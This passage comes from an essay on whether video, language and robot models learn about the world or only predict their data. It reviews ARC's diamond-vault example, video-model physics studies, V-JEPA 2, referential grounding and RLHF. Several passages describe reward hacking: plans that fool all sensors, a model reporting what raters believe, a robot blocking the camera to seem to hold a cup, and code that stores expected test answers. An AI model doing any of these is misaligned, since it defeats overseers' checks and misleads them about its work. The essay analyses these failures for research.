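Each extra sensor makes an undetected theft a hundred times rarer if the sensors fail independently, but the third sensor adds almost nothing if one trick can fool them all.

Searching for plans with good predicted readings makes this problem worse. Suppose that out of a million plans, ten protect the diamond and a thousand fool every sensor. All 1,010 have equally good predicted readings, so a system that picks one of them at random protects the diamond about 1% of the time. The prediction model may represent the difference between the two kinds of plan, but the search uses only the predicted readings.

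ARC gives a toy example of such a trick. In a grid world, two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a plate reports the weight on top of it. Someone could push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate, and the readings would look normal even though a robber had taken the diamond. The three sensors may therefore agree and still provide too little information to reveal the true state. ARC adds that a model would probably need extra training targets, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how this world works at all.

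The training data can also fail to distinguish "a diamond is there" from "the cameras show a diamond". If every diamond the cameras recorded was real, both descriptions fit the data equally well. ARC hoped to tell them apart by checking whether a model predicts a diamond for the same internal reason as in normal cases, but had not yet adequately defined such a reason.

Texts can also agree because they share a source, whether or not what they say is true. Thousands of pages say that Frodo returned to the Shire because they all derive from one novel. A text-only model can still learn that the Shire is fictional, because accounts of it don't fit with writing on other subjects the way accounts of the Moon landing fit with writing about rockets, budgets and geology. But as in Shanahan's example, the model would still complete the sentence about Frodo with "the Shire", because its output is a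 prediction of what someone wrote, even when it represents the world correctly.

### Do video models learn the laws of motion?

Whether prediction leads a model to the process behind the images is partly a matter for experiment. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested it in a simulated world where they knew the laws. They describe the state of a scene by a vector z, which might contain a ball's position and velocity. A law F changes the state from one frame to the next, and a function R draws it as an image I:

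zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + δF(zₜ)

Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here δ is the time between frames. R has the role of the camera in the vault, and the model receives only the images.

Kang and colleagues trained video diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each of three scenes. The simplest scene showed a ball moving sideways at constant speed. The other two showed two balls colliding and a ball falling while moving sideways. The model then received the first three frames of a test video, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of the 32 frames. A program measured how far the speeds in the generated video were from the correct ones.

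For the ball at constant speed, the model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. Measuring the simulator's own videos in the same way gave 0.010, so 0.012 is almost perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

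The mistakes suggest that the models imitate the most similar training examples. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction after the first few frames. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. When a test video combined features that had not occurred together in training, colour had the most influence on which examples the models imitated, followed by size, speed and shape.

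The red square poses the same problem as the dog and the kennel. In that training data, "red things are balls" holds as reliably as "things keep their shape", so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. A person would expect the square to stay square, but people have experience of many other objects. These models had learned about motion only from a few simple shapes, so the experiment is a fair test of whether accurate prediction guarantees that a model learns the law. It is weaker evidence about models trained on varied video.

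A second experiment in the same study shows that variety matters. Kang and colleagues used scenes in which a red ball and four other kinds of object fell and collided. They chose the four from eight kinds, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten combinations for testing. When they increased the training set from six combinations to 60, and from 600,000 videos to 6 million, the share of test videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. Even the smallest set contained every pair of objects, so the improvement didn't come from adding missing pairs. But these judgments are a much looser test than the speed measurements, because people could fail to notice a ball landing in the wrong place.

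### Possible and impossible videos

Good-looking clips from commercial models are harder to interpret. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with producing a basketball that bounces downstairs with realistic gravity and momentum, but the prompt had specified that the ball bounces downstairs. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that an apple in a generated video may fall either because the model represents the scene's dynamics or because the prompt mentioned a fall.

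Benchmarks usually test whether the events in a video could happen. *WorldModelBench* (2025) awards one point for each of five conditions: objects don't start moving without a force, deform strangely, pass through each other or float, and liquids flow naturally. A video can get all five points and still be a wrong prediction of what would have happened next. Wu and colleagues distinguish smooth change between frames from consistency in the depicted world. A video in which a diamond passes behind a pillar and comes out as a ruby could change smoothly between every pair of consecutive frames and still depict an inconsistent world.

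Even the best video diffusion models still frequently break physical laws, according to *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026). In the early steps of generation, an object has several candidate positions in each frame, which narrow to one by about the fifth of 50 steps. An impossible motion may therefore be fixed long before the details appear. *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that usually accompany physical laws, such as objects falling downwards, but don't apply the laws themselves as fixed constraints.

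A video model may represent more about physics than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open video generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX, with about 1 to 2 billion parameters each. They used IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that pair possible videos with impossible ones, such as videos where an object vanishes or changes shape.

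A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no internal state for an existing video. Esmati and colleagues obtained one by running the generation backwards. As in Meta's experiments with flow matching, the network outputs a direction v that leads from noise towards a clean video. They started with the clean video and repeatedly subtracted a small step in that direction:

z(t − Δ) = z(t) − Δ × v(z(t), t)

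They took 100 steps and recorded the network's vectors along the way. Then, for each layer, they trained a simple classifier on 60% of the videos to tell possible ones from impossible ones, and tested it on the other 40%.

The classifiers for WAN were right 81.27% of the time, averaged over both benchmarks, and those for its best layer were right 88.9% of the time. Classifiers that used the compressed video before it entered the network were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Another test used simulated videos of a thrown ball from Kang and colleagues' study. A simple formula could recover the ball's starting position from the network's vectors almost exactly in all three models, and its starting speed almost exactly in two.

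Esmati and colleagues go too far in describing the information about plausibility as "absent" from the compressed input, which can be turned back into the video and so must contain whatever makes the video possible or impossible. The network seems to put that information in a form that a simple classifier can use. The researchers also find this surprising in a model without a predictive objective, but removing noise is itself a kind of prediction, as it is in Meta's flow-matching models.

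It is less clear whether the generator uses this information. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time during generation and measured how much less plausible the resulting video was, according to their classifiers. In WAN, noise in the early layers had the largest effect, while the classifiers worked best on much later layers. Disturbing an early layer may simply damage everything that follows. The classifiers' accuracy also fell from 82% to 57% with 20 backward steps instead of 100, although running the generation forwards again still gave a good copy of the video. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the models represent physical laws as such.

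### Predicting features instead of pixels

According to *A Survey* (2025), the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that people build their internal models of the world through visual experience, and he proposed V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) as an alternative to generating pixels. V-JEPA learns from video by predicting abstract representations of missing parts. Meta released its successor, V-JEPA 2, in 2025.

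V-JEPA 2's training hides parts of a video. An encoder E turns the visible parts x into vectors, and a predictor P uses these, along with the positions m of the hidden parts, to predict vectors for what is missing. The correct vectors come from a second encoder, E′, which processes the complete video y. Training reduces the difference at the hidden positions:

L = ‖P(E(x), m) − sg(E′(y))‖₁

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and sg again marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. E′ is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E. Without precautions like these, the encoders could give every video the same vectors, which would make the loss zero and the features useless.

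LeCun argues against predicting pixels on the grounds that most of the detail in a video is both unpredictable and unimportant. A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf on a tree in the wind, while one that predicts features can learn to ignore the leaves and still represent the car approaching behind them. If he is right, joint models like Emu3 and Emu3.5 use much of their capacity on detail that contributes little to representing the scene.

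V-JEPA 2 is therefore not a generic predictor of its inputs. It doesn't assign a probability to a video and can't generate one, since its loss doesn't require the features to contain enough detail to reconstruct the video. On its own it takes only images and video, so it isn't a multimodal model as defined here, but it shows that a model can learn from visual data without predicting the data itself.

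LeCun's proposal doesn't solve the vault problem, however. It changes which aspects of the video a model predicts, but the target features are still computed from the video. If a real diamond and a fake produce exactly the same video, they produce exactly the same features, and the loss doesn't train the model to distinguish them. Leaving out minor detail could even make this worse if the only sign of the fake is a faint scratch that the features omit.

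The available comparison doesn't favour feature prediction either. In Esmati and colleagues' test, the classifiers were right 71.36% of the time with one version of V-JEPA 2, about ten percentage points less than with WAN. All three generators did better on average than the two versions of V-JEPA 2 tested. This counts against the idea that a model has to avoid predicting visual detail to represent physical plausibility. It doesn't show that generation is the better objective, because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

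The classifiers also needed labelled examples of impossible videos. Esmati and colleagues cite earlier work that instead used V-JEPA's own prediction error, on the assumption that the error would rise when something impossible happened. This method distinguished possible from impossible videos with high accuracy. It tests whether the model itself predicts possible events better than impossible ones, whereas a classifier shows only that the difference can be found in the model's vectors with the help of labels.

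*World Models* leaves open whether a model can learn how an environment works by watching recordings, or whether it has to intervene. Meta's navigation experiments suggest that general video can supply much of what planning requires, but a model that only watches depends on the events someone happened to record. If no recording distinguishes a diamond from a glass fake, more recordings of the same kind won't help. Someone in the vault could get a reading that tells them apart by trying to scratch the stone with a sapphire, which would mark glass but not diamond.

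## Chatbots tuned for accuracy and robots trained to act

A person in the vault can scratch the stone and see what happens, while a chatbot only receives and produces text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model needs neither eyes nor a body for its words to be about diamonds. They think a chatbot that has never processed an image can refer to things in the world, and that a model trained on hundreds of millions of photographs may fail to. Their argument first appeared as a preprint in April 2023. They revised it heavily in June 2025, and *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published the final version in February 2026.

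### What makes a state about something

The final version sets two conditions for referential grounding. The first is that an internal state carries information about a thing through a causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire. This is easy to meet, because every effect carries some information about its cause. But a state that meets only this condition can't misrepresent anything. Smoke from a stage machine, for example, doesn't misrepresent a fire, because smoke has no function.

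The second condition is that the state must have persisted because it carried that information, which gives the state a purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this idea from a biological theory of function. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, evolution kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they detect edges. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond to an edge that isn't there, they fail at their function, so it makes sense to call the response a mistake. Training can play the same role as evolution, because it strengthens the internal states that help a model succeed at its task.

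A text-only model meets the first condition indirectly, by learning from what people write about things they have encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. In a blog post on the final version, they add that language models do differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on other people's reports.

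The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, a model succeeds when it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. A state that helps it predict "the Shire" after "Frodo Baggins returned to" is as useful as one that helps it predict "Neil Armstrong". Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that chatbots are then trained further, with a different standard of success.

### From matching text to earning a reward

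This further training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. This is still prediction, since the loss is lowest when the model gives high probability to the recorded responses. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning uses the second network's scores as rewards to make high-scoring answers more probable, rather than training the model to match recorded ones.

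To keep the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training increases

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p is the model's probability distribution over answers, p₀ is the distribution before tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a question x, the best possible distribution is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

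Suppose that, before tuning, a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.75 when asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't visible from there, but people have long claimed that it is. During tuning, the answer that raters prefer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0.

| Tuning | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.250 |
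| Raters prefer "no", β = 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Raters prefer "no", β = 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| Raters prefer "yes", β = 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Shanahan thought that tuning on human approval still produces a model of how words are distributed, slightly skewed towards words that raters like. The formula supports part of this, because the tuned model still gives every answer a probability by reweighting the old one, so an answer that was impossible before tuning stays impossible. But the skew can be large. With a weak penalty, the share of "no" answers rises from a quarter to nearly all.

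Tuning also changes what the probabilities mean. Before tuning, 0.25 was an estimate of how often "no" would follow the question in text like the training data, whereas the 0.98 after tuning doesn't estimate how often it follows in any body of text. Success is now measured by approval, although one could still call 0.98 a prediction of what an approved answer would be. Training Emu3 on preferences similarly made its pictures more popular with human raters but statistically less like real photographs. So a tuned model is no longer a generic predictor of its data, even if it uses only text.

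Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this to reference with a simple case. Judges compare answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and tuning makes the truer answers more probable. Tuning then strengthens an internal state that carries information about the Moon landing, because that state helps the model give true answers about the landing. This gives the state the function of tracking something outside language. It can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

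In the 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière relied mainly on this argument and wrote that models without such tuning were less obvious candidates for referential grounding. The 2025 revision adds that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common goals of tuning, also depend on what happens in the world. For example, advice on fixing a dripping tap is helpful only if following it stops the drip.

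### Can a small amount of tuning make the difference?

Grindrod (2024) objects that tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". Pretrained models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if tuning determined whether they have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is and whether its internal states have meaning are separate questions. Simple animals can have meaningful internal states, and a complex system can produce impressive output without any. On their view, whether a state has meaning depends on why it persisted, no matter how little tuning improved the model's performance.

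One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's own thought experiments shows a drawback of this reply. In it, developers pretrain one model and tune it for accuracy. A second model only goes through pretraining but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model lacks whatever reference the first one gained from tuning. But the two would give the same answers to every question and have identical internal vectors, so no test of behaviour or internal states could tell them apart. Evidence about reference therefore has to include how developers trained the model.

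Their second argument is that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small Transformer that learned to predict moves from records of Othello, a board game. Researchers found directions in its internal vectors that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed the vectors as if one piece had switched sides, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Training strengthened the internal states that tracked the board because tracking it is an efficient way to predict legal moves.

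The preprint presented this as a speculative extension, with Othello-GPT in a footnote. The revision gives the extension its own section but still limits it to narrow domains, because few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's.

### Why pictures may not be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière stated in their preprint that image models like CLIP fail to achieve referential grounding, but in the revision they only call it "doubtful" that these models can. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and they find no clear pressure on its internal states to track the world beyond what the matching requires.

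But Othello-GPT's training also rewarded tracking the board only as far as it helped predict moves. If tracking the board was an efficient way to do that, tracking dogs may be an efficient way to match captions about dogs to pictures. A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that the record of a game determines the board position exactly, while a model may match a caption about a dog to a picture by detecting a kennel instead of the dog. This difference is one of degree and depends on the training pictures.

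According to the revision, Flamingo and LLaVA inherit any reference their language models already have, and connecting them to an image encoder adds none. The revision describes both language models as frozen, but LLaVA's was trained further in its second stage. That stage still rewarded LLaVA for matching answers from a text-only GPT-4, so it is a poor example of selection for accuracy about pictures. The argument doesn't rule out all multimodal models. The preprint allowed that one could qualify if its developers tuned it for truthfulness, as they do with text-only chatbots.

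*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) is more pessimistic, concluding that aligning image vectors with word vectors can't solve the grounding problem. It argues that a mapping between the two can't determine what either refers to, because structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that resemblance isn't sufficient. The *Critique* also argues that such vectors can't have the history that reference requires.

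The preprint also included a thought experiment that the revision leaves out. A device records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a model learns to predict what comes next in the recording. The model would connect a word like "football" with everything the person saw, heard and did while playing. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that it would have as much sensorimotor grounding as one could ask for, but that this alone wouldn't give it referential grounding, since it would still only predict recordings. They granted that its data would contain far more information about the world than text does.

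This imaginary model is like Emu3 with every sense added. The later argument from pretraining makes the verdict on it less certain, because tracking the ball would surely help a model predict what the player sees next. Even if reference doesn't require images or a body, they may make it much easier to achieve.

### What raters select for

Real judges can only rank answers by what they believe, unlike the judges in the simple case, who rank them by truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* argues that a pretrained model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. In the last row of the Great Wall table, tuning that works exactly as designed makes the model almost certain of a falsehood.

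In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also choose the settings of simple control devices because those settings guide successful behaviour, and that people judge the success in both cases. He asks why one system should have meaning and the other not.

The model learns about the world through people, but so does someone who reads about uranium in a book, so this isn't a decisive objection. If raters look up the facts before choosing an answer, those facts help explain their choice, and therefore why a state that tracks the facts persists in the model.

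The harder problem is that raters sometimes prefer false answers. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the false answer in 50 of them. A model that always favours the true answer agrees with the raters 950 times, while one that favours the answer they believe agrees all 1,000 times. The second model therefore does better in training, and the same problem arises for the reporter in the vault.

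A theory based on selection therefore needs a way to determine what a state was selected for when two descriptions fit its history. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who treat theories of content as scientific explanations, regard traditional worries about this as misguided. But the choice between descriptions can have practical consequences. A state for dogs and a state for dogs or kennels may have the same history if the training pictures never showed a kennel without a dog, yet they lead to different answers about an empty kennel. Better training data can remove a particular ambiguity, but not every ambiguity.

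Some critics reject the whole approach. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the same words can express different things, so their meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Another commenter on the blog post argues that causal relations can't explain meaning at all, since a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything. The argument about intentions is a more serious challenge to the idea that a model's sentences have meaning, but it leaves open whether the model's internal states represent something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

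### Do rewards make a model use the picture?

Reinforcement learning can also change how a vision-language model uses images. In the earlier example, bananas are yellow in 90% of the photographs. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that always answers "yellow" averages 0.9, and using the photograph perfectly adds only 0.1. When the question is which hand someone is waving, using the photograph adds 0.5. As with the ordinary loss, the photograph helps most when the answer is hard to guess without it.

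The two kinds of training differ more when the correct answer is one the model rarely gives. Suppose it gives "green" a probability of 0.01 for a photograph of a green banana. In next-token training, the recorded answer is "green", so the loss is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, and training strongly raises the probability of "green". In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from answers it produces. One common method samples several answers and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With eight samples, there is a 0.99⁸, or about 92%, chance that none of them is "green", in which case all eight score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

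Rewards may therefore strengthen a model's use of the image on questions it already sometimes answers correctly, and do little where its language prior is very strong. The results described earlier give this only weak support. Lee and colleagues' finished system did much better on MMMU-Pro with the images than without, but they had trained its projector with an ordinary loss before using rewards, so the gap doesn't show what the rewards added.

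*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* found that models trained to reason at length were misled by a swapped picture more than their ordinary counterparts. Developers often train such models with rewards for correct final answers, which are the same whether the model re-examined the picture or only wrote that it did. But these models may also have learned from written examples of long reasoning, so the rewards may not be the cause. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one by imitation and one by reward, and compare how much each relies on the image.

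### A model that suggests steps and a model that moves the arm

Robots provide another way to check words against the world, but only if the model receives the result. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a text-only language model breaks an instruction into steps that the robot can already perform. The system multiplies the language model's probability for each step by a separate estimate of how likely the step is to succeed from the robot's current position.

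Suppose someone has spilled a drink. With made-up numbers, the language model gives "find a vacuum cleaner" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If the estimated chances of success are 0.1 and 0.8, the products are 0.05 and 0.24, so the robot looks for a sponge. The surroundings affect the robot's choice without changing what the language model has learned.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that SayCan's body adds nothing to its language model's referential grounding, because nobody trains that model further on whether the robot's actions succeed. This seems right about the language model but may not be right about the whole system, since the part that estimates success could have a history better suited to grounding. In their blog post, they ask which part of a combined system has representational content but leave the question open.

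RT-2, from 2023, is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements itself. It divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 steps and represents each movement as a short series of tokens. The same network can therefore output the words "a sponge" or the tokens that move the arm towards one.

Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series also output actions. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, developers train these models on combinations of images, language, the robot's joint positions, recorded movements and task descriptions. They argue that training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states contribute to actions with the intended results. They now consider such models the most interesting cases of multimodal and embodied AI.

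### Copying a movement and succeeding at a task

Whether that argument works depends on the training objective, which a list of training data doesn't reveal. RT-2 learned from recorded demonstrations. Its loss has the same form as LLaVA's, with v as the camera image, q as the instruction and a₁, …, aₙ as the tokens of the recorded movement.

This is next-token prediction with movements in place of words. The robot doesn't have to move during training, and the loss doesn't depend on whether it would have picked up the sponge.

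In a made-up example, a recorded demonstration consists of 50 movements, 49 through empty air and one that closes the gripper around a cup. One model is 1 cm off in each of the 49 movements and exactly right at the cup. Another is exactly right in the air and 2 cm off at the cup. If the loss is the average squared error, the first model's loss is 0.98 and the second's is 0.08. By that measure the second model imitates the demonstration much better, but it misses the cup. Emu3's loss had a similar weakness, because it counted a token for the grass as much as a token for the dog.

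Small mistakes can also accumulate. A robot with a 1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps completes all 100 without a slip only about 37% of the time. A demonstrator who rarely slips produces few recordings of how to recover.

To learn from outcomes, a robot has to act. Suppose it makes an attempt, and R is 1 if it lifts the cup and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the model so as to increase

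R × [log p(a₁ | v, q) + … + log p(aₙ | v, q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

for the movements the robot itself made. The sum is the same as in imitation, but now the result of the attempt multiplies it. If R were always 1 and the movements came from a demonstrator, this would be imitation. In other words, imitation treats every recording as a success and never learns from a failure. In practice, developers usually subtract an average score from R, so that failed attempts make the movements that led to them less probable.

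In the cup example, the first robot would now do better than the second, because a robot loses the whole reward if it misses the cup but loses nothing for errors in the air. The data also depend on what the robot does. If it reaches for a photograph of a cup, its gripper closes on paper, regardless of what the caption writers believed. This resembles the exception Shanahan allowed for a system that checks its statements and changes when they are false.

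Training on demonstrations has some connection to success because people mostly record attempts that work. To predict how a skilled person will reach for a cup, a model needs information about where the cup is. Learning to predict could therefore give a robot states that refer to cups, for the same reason that Othello-GPT could have states that refer to squares on a board. By this measure, a text-only chatbot tuned for accuracy has moved further from pure prediction than a robot that has only copied recordings.

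The preprint describes an experiment that combines the two kinds of learning. Hill and colleagues (2020) placed an agent in a simulated room with unfamiliar objects. When the agent looked at an object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent earned a reward if it followed an instruction such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's words refer to the objects in its virtual world. To earn the reward, the agent had to connect the new word with the right object and find that object again in a different place, which it couldn't do just by continuing the sentence.

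Training still requires a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. If that judgment relies on a camera, a robot could earn the reward by placing its hand between the lens and the cup, so that it appears to be holding the cup. This is a small version of the vault problem, and learning from outcomes can make it worse, because the robot tries many movements and repeats the ones that earn a reward. A scale under the cup would detect this trick but might not detect others.

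Text-only models can learn from outcomes too. A model that writes a program can receive a reward when the program passes a set of tests. This reward doesn't depend on a rater's judgment or require a camera or body. But the tests cover only some possible inputs, so a program that stores the expected answers earns the same reward as one that works.
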